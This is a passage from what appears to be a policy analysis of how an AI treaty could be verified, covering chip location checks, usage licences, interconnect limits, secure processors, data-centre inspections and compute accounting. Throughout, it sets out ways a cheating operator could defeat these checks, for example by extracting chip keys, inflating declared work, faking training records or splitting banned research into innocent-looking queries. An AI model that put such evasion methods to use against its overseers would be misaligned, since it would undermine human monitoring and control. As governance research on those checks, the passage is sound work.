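A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

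If a chip registered in Singapore answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away by fibre, or 750 if its owner somehow had a link at the full speed of light, so it isn't in mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. An owner can make a chip appear farther away by adding delay, but can't make it appear nearer than it is, because the signal still has to travel the distance.

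The check is less useful when a chip in its declared location replies slowly. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a reply after 30 milliseconds would be consistent with either Singapore or Shenzhen. The servers therefore have to be close to the chips. Even then, moving a chip 10 kilometres across a city changes the delay by only a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary variation in traffic would hide. A location check can show that a chip has stayed in the right country, but hardly that it has stayed in its declared building.

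Scher and Thiergart consider the private key the main security problem. Anyone who extracts it can install it on a computer in Singapore and use the chip in China. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline, in which case the check shows that the chip has stopped responding but not where it went. A treaty would need to count chips that stop responding as missing, much as the MIRI draft counts broken chips as working.

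Nvidia's location verification software uses the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as precisely as other internet services can, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Nvidia planned the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional update. On 30 November 2026, with Congress asking how its chips had reached China, the company announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement covers 100,000 chips, roughly 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

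Congress may also require location checks by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it doesn't have to be electronic, and periodic visits by auditors would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that predictable visits give an owner time to move the evidence. That seems right, and a treaty that relied on visits would need to make some of them unannounced.

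The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia's November announcement is strong evidence that rough location checks are feasible in data centres that cooperate, but it doesn't show how well they would work against an owner who wants to defeat them.

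In mid-November, senators were considering whether to add the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. That act's future was uncertain after the midterm elections, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The bill covers only chips abroad, but a treaty with China would presumably need the same checks on chips in the United States.

A location check has the same effect at every stage of a model's development and use. Sixteen H100s in a permitted country will pass it whether they are used to serve Mistral Large 4 to customers or to remove its safety training.

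### Usage licences

The Chip Security Act would help officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. A usage licence would do that automatically:

1. An issuer signs a digital licence for one chip, valid for a set number of hours.
2. The chip checks the signature and counts the hours down as it runs.
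3. When they run out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new licence.

The owner could deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip need not be online. The chip does need a counter that the owner can't reset and a circuit that stops it when the licensed hours run out.

The length of the licence determines how much work a stolen or diverted chip can do. Sixteen H100s with 30-day licences can provide 11,520 chip-hours. That is under half a percent of what DeepSeek-V3 took, and a quarter of the 46,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used for R1, excluding R1-Zero. But it is more than enough to distil R1 into a model with 32 billion weights, which takes 16 H100s four to six days, so even a one-week licence would be long enough.

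Unlike a limit on training, a licence also restricts people who already have a model's weights, because they can't run the model on an unlicensed chip. But they could still run it on older chips or a desktop computer, and an owner with a valid licence can use the chip for anything.

Foster wants a system of this kind. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation the following year requiring licences to operate advanced chips.

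Nvidia has argued against any remote off switch. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A week earlier, the Chinese government had summoned the company over American proposals to track exported chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure its foreign customers, but the security worry is reasonable. Anyone who stole the licence issuer's signing key could license smuggled chips, and an issuer that stopped signing could shut down a country's data centres.

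*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action when safeguards can also be used to punish. This creates an awkward choice for two rivals such as the United States and China. If a chip stops only when both governments refuse to renew its licence, either one can keep its own secret projects running. Requiring both to approve each renewal would let each government turn off the other's chips. The first rule is much easier for the two to agree on, but it is much less useful against a state that cheats.

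### Fast links inside, slow links outside

Interconnect limits are meant to allow people to run models while preventing them from training large ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very narrow link to the outside, wide enough for text but not for the corrections, or gradients, that chips exchange in training. (The 2022 export rule tested the links between individual chips, which this design leaves fast.)

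A limit of 25 megabits a second on outside communication would be just enough for a busy text service running on 128 H100s, but not for one that handles video. At the speeds estimated earlier for Mistral Large 4, those chips would write between 22,000 and 61,000 tokens a second. A token is about four bytes of text, so the answers would need at most 2 megabits a second. If users' prompts are ten times as long as the answers, the prompts would need up to 20 more.

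An ordinary training run split between several such groups, however, would spend almost all its time sending data. For a model with 72 billion weights, the size of Covenant-72B, each group would have to send 144 gigabytes of corrections at every step, at two bytes per weight. Going by the pace of Covenant's participants, 128 H100s would compute a step in about six seconds and then take 13 hours to send the result.

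| What crosses the link | Size | Time at 25 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections for 72 billion weights | 144 GB | 13 hours |
| The same, compressed as for Covenant-72B | 2 GB | 10 to 11 minutes |
| DeepSeek's examples for distilling R1 | 17 GB | 1.5 hours |
| A low-rank add-on for a 70-billion-weight model | 0.5 GB | under 3 minutes |
| 10,000 fine-tuning examples | 40 MB | 13 seconds |

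Low-communication training removes most of this obstacle. If the groups exchanged compressed corrections only every 500 steps, they would compute for about 47 minutes and then send data for about 11, though it's uncertain how well Covenant's compression would work with intervals that long.

Inspectors could tighten the limit by restricting incoming and outgoing traffic separately. If a group could send out only 2 megabits a second, which is enough for its answers, each compressed exchange would take more than two hours, and the groups would train at little more than a third of their normal speed. Thieves would also need seven weeks to copy Large 4's weights through the outgoing link, though an employee could still carry them out on a hard drive.

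Jobs that fit inside one group are a bigger problem, because they need almost no outside traffic. On MIRI's assumptions, a single group of 128 H100s would reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. It could do all of DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero and R1 in 48 days. Enforcing limits that low would require much smaller groups, probably of 16 chips or fewer. But 16 H100s have barely enough memory for Large 4 at 8-bit precision, so groups that small would hinder the ordinary use the design is supposed to allow.

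Reinforcement learning can also be spread across several groups, because only the updated weights are too large for the link, and a low-rank add-on can be sent in their place. At 25 megabits a second, sending V3's full weights 500 times, as in the earlier example of a run of R1's size, would take more than three years. Sending the add-on 500 times would take about ten days in total, spread over the run.

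Scher and Thiergart think data centres could probably adopt interconnect limits with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building to check that nobody had added a cable, but they wouldn't have to read anyone's code. The limits restrict large pretraining runs that use ordinary methods but do little about anything smaller.

### Chips that can only run models

Scher and Thiergart also recommend starting work early on inference-only chips. These are difficult to design because training and inference use the same multiplications and additions. A manufacturer can make a chip bad at training, as Nvidia did with the H20, but such a chip can still train models, though slowly.

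One option would be to build a single model's weights permanently into the chip. Nobody could use that chip to train a model or run a different one, but it would be nearly worthless once a better model came out. Another option would be to make a chip that loads only weights signed by an approved authority. Training constantly produces new weights, which would have no signature, so the chip would not load them. It would also block an open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed, which no limit on training compute can do.

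Chips that run only approved models would require a great deal of bureaucracy, because someone would have to approve every model and every low-rank add-on that anyone wanted to run on them. Distillation would also remain partly possible, since an approved model could still generate training examples for a student model on other hardware. As long as ordinary AI chips are easy to get, a cheater would use those instead.

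### Security processors in a sealed box

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the owner declared. It can also enforce an interconnect limit by controlling which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A sealed enclosure protects the hardware and, in one version, destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

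This builds on Shavit's scheme of recording fingerprints of the weights, which needs security features that many existing chips lack. A separate processor could do the same job for an older chip. It could also keep some information secret from the inspectors by reporting only whether the memory matched the declaration.

The destructive enclosure would need to be very reliable. If the world's AI chips were all H100s, they would fill almost two million eight-chip servers, each costing around $250,000. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, owners would lose about $500 million of equipment annually. A false alarm would do less damage if the enclosure only erased the secure processor's key. The chip would survive, but its owner could no longer prove what it was doing and would have to explain the lost key to inspectors.

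Both sides would also have to trust the device. Baker and colleagues describe monitoring devices that the parties vet together, but say that detecting hidden hardware flaws still needs research. China has already discouraged its companies from buying the H20 over security worries, so it is unlikely to accept an American-made processor with access to its AI chips' memory, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept a Chinese one.

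FlexHEG could in principle distinguish between the stages of a model's life, because the processor could detect whether the weights were changing. How much it caught would depend on how often it took snapshots. At one snapshot every ten days on average, the rate in the earlier example, a chip in DeepSeek's 57-day training run would almost certainly have saved some evidence of it. A four-hour fine-tuning job on two chips would have about a 3% chance of appearing in a snapshot. Hourly snapshots would catch nearly all such jobs but would also produce an enormous amount of data about harmless work, which people or software would have to check.

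Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. That limit is sensible for overseeing the largest developers, but it leaves out almost every case of fine-tuning and distillation in the earlier sections, as well as DeepSeek's work on R1, which used 512 chips for less than two weeks.

### Development times

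Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that developing chip safeguards would take two to five years. If serious work had started at once, the first results would have been due between 2026 and 2029. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of FlexHEG. They thought engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips, so a project started that month would be finishing about now.

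Progress since then has been uneven. Location software went from private demonstrations in late 2025 to a requirement for some cloud companies a year later, at the fast end of the 2024 estimate. But it is the easiest safeguard to build, because it uses security features that Nvidia's chips already had. Safeguards that would have to withstand a hostile government have developed more slowly. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies they reviewed had yet to be built or stress-tested. They expected both built-in and attached safeguards to remain possible to circumvent until researchers made substantial progress.

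The two estimates also measure different things. A team can test a FlexHEG prototype in a laboratory long before any government trusts it, and adding a feature to a chip means waiting for the next chip design and then for factories to produce it. A treaty signed in 2027 could probably include rough location checks from the start, but it would have to rely on inspectors for the rest for several years.

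### Chips already sold

New safeguards do not affect the 15.7 million H100-equivalents already owned at the end of 2025, or the many sold since.

Retrofitting, where it works, is the quickest way to add safeguards to existing chips. A software update can add a location check to a chip with the right security features. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside chips that lack those features, and Baker and colleagues think some attached devices could monitor even insecure chips. But the strongest retrofits would need new hardware around the chip, and putting a safeguard inside the chip might mean replacing it.

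Governments could also consolidate old chips in a few large data centres, as Article V of the MIRI draft would have members do. Guards, cameras and regular counts can then make up for some of the electronic safeguards those chips lack. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, which makes consolidation the most practical option for the first years of a treaty.

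The slowest way to deal with old chips that lack safeguards is to wait for them to wear out or become too expensive to run. If every new chip had safeguards and owners retired a fifth of the remaining old ones each year, a third of the 2025 stock would still be in use after five years. After ten years, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents would remain, enough for 2,700 hidden clusters of 624 chips, each able to train a model like V3 in a year. A treaty would also have to fund, or at least verify, the destruction of retired chips, because cheats would want to buy them second-hand.

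A treaty might even keep old chips in use for longer. Companies now replace working chips because rivals are training larger models on newer ones. If a treaty stopped that race, an H100 would stay useful for much longer, and any improvement in training methods would make it even more useful. Retrofitting and consolidation don't help with the chips that matter most here, since an owner hiding 16 H100s won't bring them in for an upgrade.

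## Inspecting data centres

A treaty needs human inspectors until chips can report on their own work in a way that rival governments trust. Article VII of the MIRI draft would open every declared data centre to continuous inspection. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching a large pretraining run there, but it would be much harder to tell whether a finished model is being used to answer customers or to do research that the treaty bans.

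### What Article VII allows

The treaty's technical body chooses the inspection methods. The draft by Scher and colleagues lists the main candidates, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators also declare what work their chips did, and the technical body can rerun samples of that work to check whether the results match. The list also includes features in the chips themselves, such as a remote off switch for the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China.

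If the technical body decides that these methods don't give enough assurance at a site, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator. Operators would probably fight this rule harder than any other, since inspectors could shut down a very expensive data centre without having found a violation.

Article V makes inspections easier by requiring that a team can reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It also calls on members to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which leaves inspectors less unrelated computing to rule out.

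Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors than other sites. Scher and colleagues admit that treaty members may see this as unfair. A member that wanted to cheat would also see these sites as the obvious place for a secret project.

### Missile plants, seals and slaughterhouses

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of each other's former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they couldn't go inside the plant or the vehicle.

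Watching the gates of a data centre may not reveal that a trained model has left, because the model can leave over a network cable or on a drive in somebody's pocket. The method works for missiles because they have to leave on a large vehicle. Inspectors outside a data centre could still learn a little from its power use, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require inspectors, cameras or chip safeguards inside.

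Inspectors go inside nuclear facilities, and the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and about 400 radiation and other sensors. A seal on a container of plutonium shows that nobody has taken any out, but a seal on a server rack would show only that nobody had removed a chip or added a cable, not what the chips were computing.

The START treaty of 1991 is a closer precedent for operators declaring their chips' work, because it involved sharing data. Each side gave the other almost all the measurements that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment and formatting details needed to read them.

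Governments also station inspectors permanently in private businesses. Every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has two resident inspectors, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is present. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) suggests similarly placing auditors inside AI companies to check that those claiming to have stopped frontier training really have.

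### One month at one site

Take a site with 1,000 H100s that serves Mistral Large 4 to customers. An inspection covering 30 days could go like this, using methods that Baker and colleagues describe:

1. The operator declares that the chips generated 2.5 trillion tokens, and keeps the prompts and answers.
2. Inspectors pick some answers at random and run the same prompts again on computers that both sides trust.
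3. Meters on the servers' power supply show how many chips were active, and for how long. Here all 1,000 ran the whole time, which makes 720,000 chip-hours.
4. Inspectors work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and subtract them from the total. The remainder has to be too small for a banned training run.

Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Each token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, so the declared work comes to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 running at full rated speed does 3.564 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Suppose the inspectors think the best anyone can achieve on this kind of work is 10% of that speed:

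2.5 × 10²³ ÷ (3.564 × 10¹⁸ × 10%) ≈ 701,500 chip-hours

That leaves 18,500 chip-hours unexplained, or 2.6% of the total. It is as if 26 of the 1,000 chips had been used for something else all month.

| Hidden job | Chip-hours needed | Time to collect them at 18,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model | 8 | 20 minutes |
| Distilling R1 into a model with 32 billion weights | 1,500–2,300 | 2 to 4 days |
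| DeepSeek's work on R1, without R1-Zero | 46,000 | 2½ months |
| DeepSeek-V3's full training | 2.79 million | 12 years |

The accounts would therefore rule out secretly training a model like V3 at this site, but they could miss more than 2,000 small fine-tuning jobs a month. Inspectors would also have to add up the unaccounted chip-hours over time. With the faster chips that MIRI assumes, 18,500 chip-hours a month would reach the draft's post-training cap in six weeks and its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 months.

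The same percentage gap is much more dangerous at a large site. With 100,000 H100s, a 2.6% gap is about 2,600 chips, which could train V3 in a month and a half. Inspectors there would have to account for all but one in every 3,000 chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP over a whole year, again on the MIRI assumptions.

### Where the errors come from

That precision looks out of reach for now, because the calculation depends on the 10%, which no meter measures directly. According to Baker and colleagues, an operator can achieve anything from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's rated speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

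If this operator has secretly found a way to reach 11%, it needs only 638,000 chip-hours for the declared work and has 82,000 to spare, more than four times the gap that inspectors can see. That would cover the 46,000 chip-hours for R1, though V3 would still take almost three years.

An honest but less skilled operator has the opposite problem. At 9%, the chips would generate about 2.3 trillion tokens in the month, and inspectors using their formula would be unable to account for 72,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, which is sensible but would mean giving technology to a rival.

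Inspectors could instead estimate the work from the electricity that the chips use, but energy use also depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the weather. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta noticed that speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is more than a third of the 2.6% gap.

A third method compares power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. This might expose an operator that switches between two jobs. But Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might do the declared work in fewer chip-hours and still imitate the expected pattern.

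Before accusing anyone over inconsistent figures, inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate one part of the site, or demand a temporary pause. A treaty would need steps like these because the margins are so wide that honest operators would often fail the first check.

### Running the work again

An operator can also hide chip-hours by exaggerating the work it did. It might count the same answers twice, or claim that Large 4 wrote answers that came from a smaller model. Checking a random sample can catch this and takes little compute. If one declared answer in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. Sixteen H100s could regenerate 3,000 answers of the usual length in less than two hours.

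The re-run has to give the same result, but a language model doesn't always produce the same output from the same input. Computers round numbers, and a graphics chip may add up a long list in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In some mixture-of-experts models, the choice of experts also depends on which other customers' requests the chip is handling at the time.

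Baker and colleagues list six such problems and think fairly simple changes can fix them all. The operator would record its random choices, save whole batches of requests, and use whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't change the result. Storing the data would add about 0.01% to the cost of running the model. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since some customers now pay for services that promise not to store their data.

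Training is harder to check. The operator saves versions of the model during training, and inspectors rerun the training between two of them. A dishonest operator could write code that appears to train the model but copies in weights prepared earlier. It could also choose the data so that a fake training record appears to produce the right weights. To prevent this, inspectors could require random starting weights and a random order of training data, and test whether each saved version has memorised the data it was just trained on.

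In reinforcement learning, the training data can't be put in a random order beforehand, because the model generates it during training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data, but they offer no proven method for doing so. This is a serious gap because the largest post-training runs now rely on reinforcement learning.

All this re-running needs computers that neither side can tamper with or use for spying. In one design, the inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, while the inspected side controls the room that houses them, with guards who search everyone leaving and can block radio signals. The machines take in large amounts of data and ideally release only a short verdict. As far as published work shows, no two rival governments have built such a site.

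### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues break the inspectors' task into four claims. The operator's declarations are accurate, the declared work is legal, known data centres do no undeclared work, and there are no hidden clusters. A cheat will attack whichever claim is easiest to fake, so perfect accounts at declared sites are of little use if a government can hide chips elsewhere. To protect all four claims, they propose six layers of checks:

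| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of its own work | Attackers may break the features, and weak chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy some of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Meters support the compute accounts, and trusted computers re-run samples | Measurements are imprecise |
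| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in private | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each government spies on the others | Third countries can't easily check the findings |

In principle, each layer could check all four claims by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

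In practice, states could still get around the first three, and Baker and colleagues give some evidence for this. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. In 2024, Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own security technology and that of its competitor AMD. These were ordinary commercial products, but a treaty would need features that could withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

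Very little money has gone into solving this. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on FlexHEG, the secure processor that sits beside an AI chip. That would buy about sixteen servers of the kind inspectors would guard. They also count an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025.

The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. Inspectors could open an office near an AI company and have employees visit regularly. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini.

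The only potential witness to an illicit $16 fine-tuning job is the person who runs it. Baker and colleagues, who study only large-scale work, accept that smaller jobs could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. Even large projects may have fewer witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Permitted answers and banned research

Even if the compute accounts were perfect and showed that the site spent the whole month running Large 4, inspectors would not know what the model was used for. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

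Good and bad uses of a model look alike from outside a data centre. Using a model to speed up a hospital's software and using it to find a cheaper way to train its successor both involve writing code. Both uses run the same weights and draw the same amount of power, and the network traffic may not distinguish them. Inspectors would have to read the model's inputs and outputs to tell them apart.

AI companies already scan conversations for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how thorough this scanning is, or whether it would remain reliable with more capable models. The amount of text is also a problem. If the answers at the example site were as long as R1's training examples, the site would produce about 470 million a month. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 470,000 false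 alarms a month. If each inspector read 100 a day, this site of only 1,000 chips would need more than 150 inspectors.

AI auditors could read the confidential material instead of human inspectors. Baker and colleagues like this idea because an AI system's memory of the material can be wiped, unlike a person's. They also say it's unclear when such auditors will be reliable enough.

Even an inspector who read everything perfectly would need a clear rule for which research is banned. The MIRI draft's research ban exempts applications such as drug discovery, but a better way to train a chemistry model might well work on a language model too. A careful cheater could also split a banned project into hundreds of innocent-looking questions.

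### The assumption of August 2025

Scher and colleagues could set most of this aside because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Evidence from 2026 makes that assumption harder to defend.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the exact number is somewhat doubtful. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

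These two findings are compatible. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, the whole programme would run only about 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace. Real research is messier, because Claude's part takes time and people can use the hours it saves for something else.

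The assumption may still be roughly right about the speed of progress, but it is out of date about what models can do. The trend matters more than the current level, because a treaty would take years to negotiate and Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Scher sees this as one of the main dangers of delay. Inspectors can keep track of a limited number of researchers while humans do most AI research, but once AI systems do most of it, inspectors have to find out whether anyone, anywhere, is running a capable model on questions about AI development.

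The shortage of chips would still slow a secret project. New training methods need testing, and even on the MIRI assumptions, a room with 16 H100s would need about a week to run one experiment of 10²² FLOP. The chips could run a few hundred copies of Large 4 to come up with ideas, but only if the experiments stopped. A hidden group would therefore have far more ideas than it could test, though it might make real progress on methods that work at small scale, such as better fine-tuning.

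### Keeping weights inside monitored sites

Inspectors can't monitor all use of a model unless they know where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. Customers could still send questions from anywhere and get answers.

A narrow outgoing link would make the weights harder to steal, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Baker and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which the weights stay encrypted and only chips with the right security features can unlock them, so a stolen copy would be useless. This might let inspectors track even small uses of the most capable models, which the other layers can't do. But it relies on chip features and network taps that a determined government could still defeat.

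Scher and Thiergart also propose training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think a few years of research could probably achieve this for models like those of 2024, though it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. This training works well combined with keeping the weights from users, because users without the weights can't fine-tune the refusal away.

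Containment doesn't stop distillation, because the model's answers still leave the data centre. The site's operator would have to look for the same suspicious account patterns that Anthropic looks for now.

Containment also cannot do anything about weights that are already public. People have copies of R1 and Large 4 on their own machines, and nobody has a list of those machines. A treaty could still contain the best closed models if nobody had stolen them first. Epoch AI estimates that those models are only about four months ahead of the open ones, but that lead may be worth protecting if a model's share of AI research can go from under 1% to 26% in six months.
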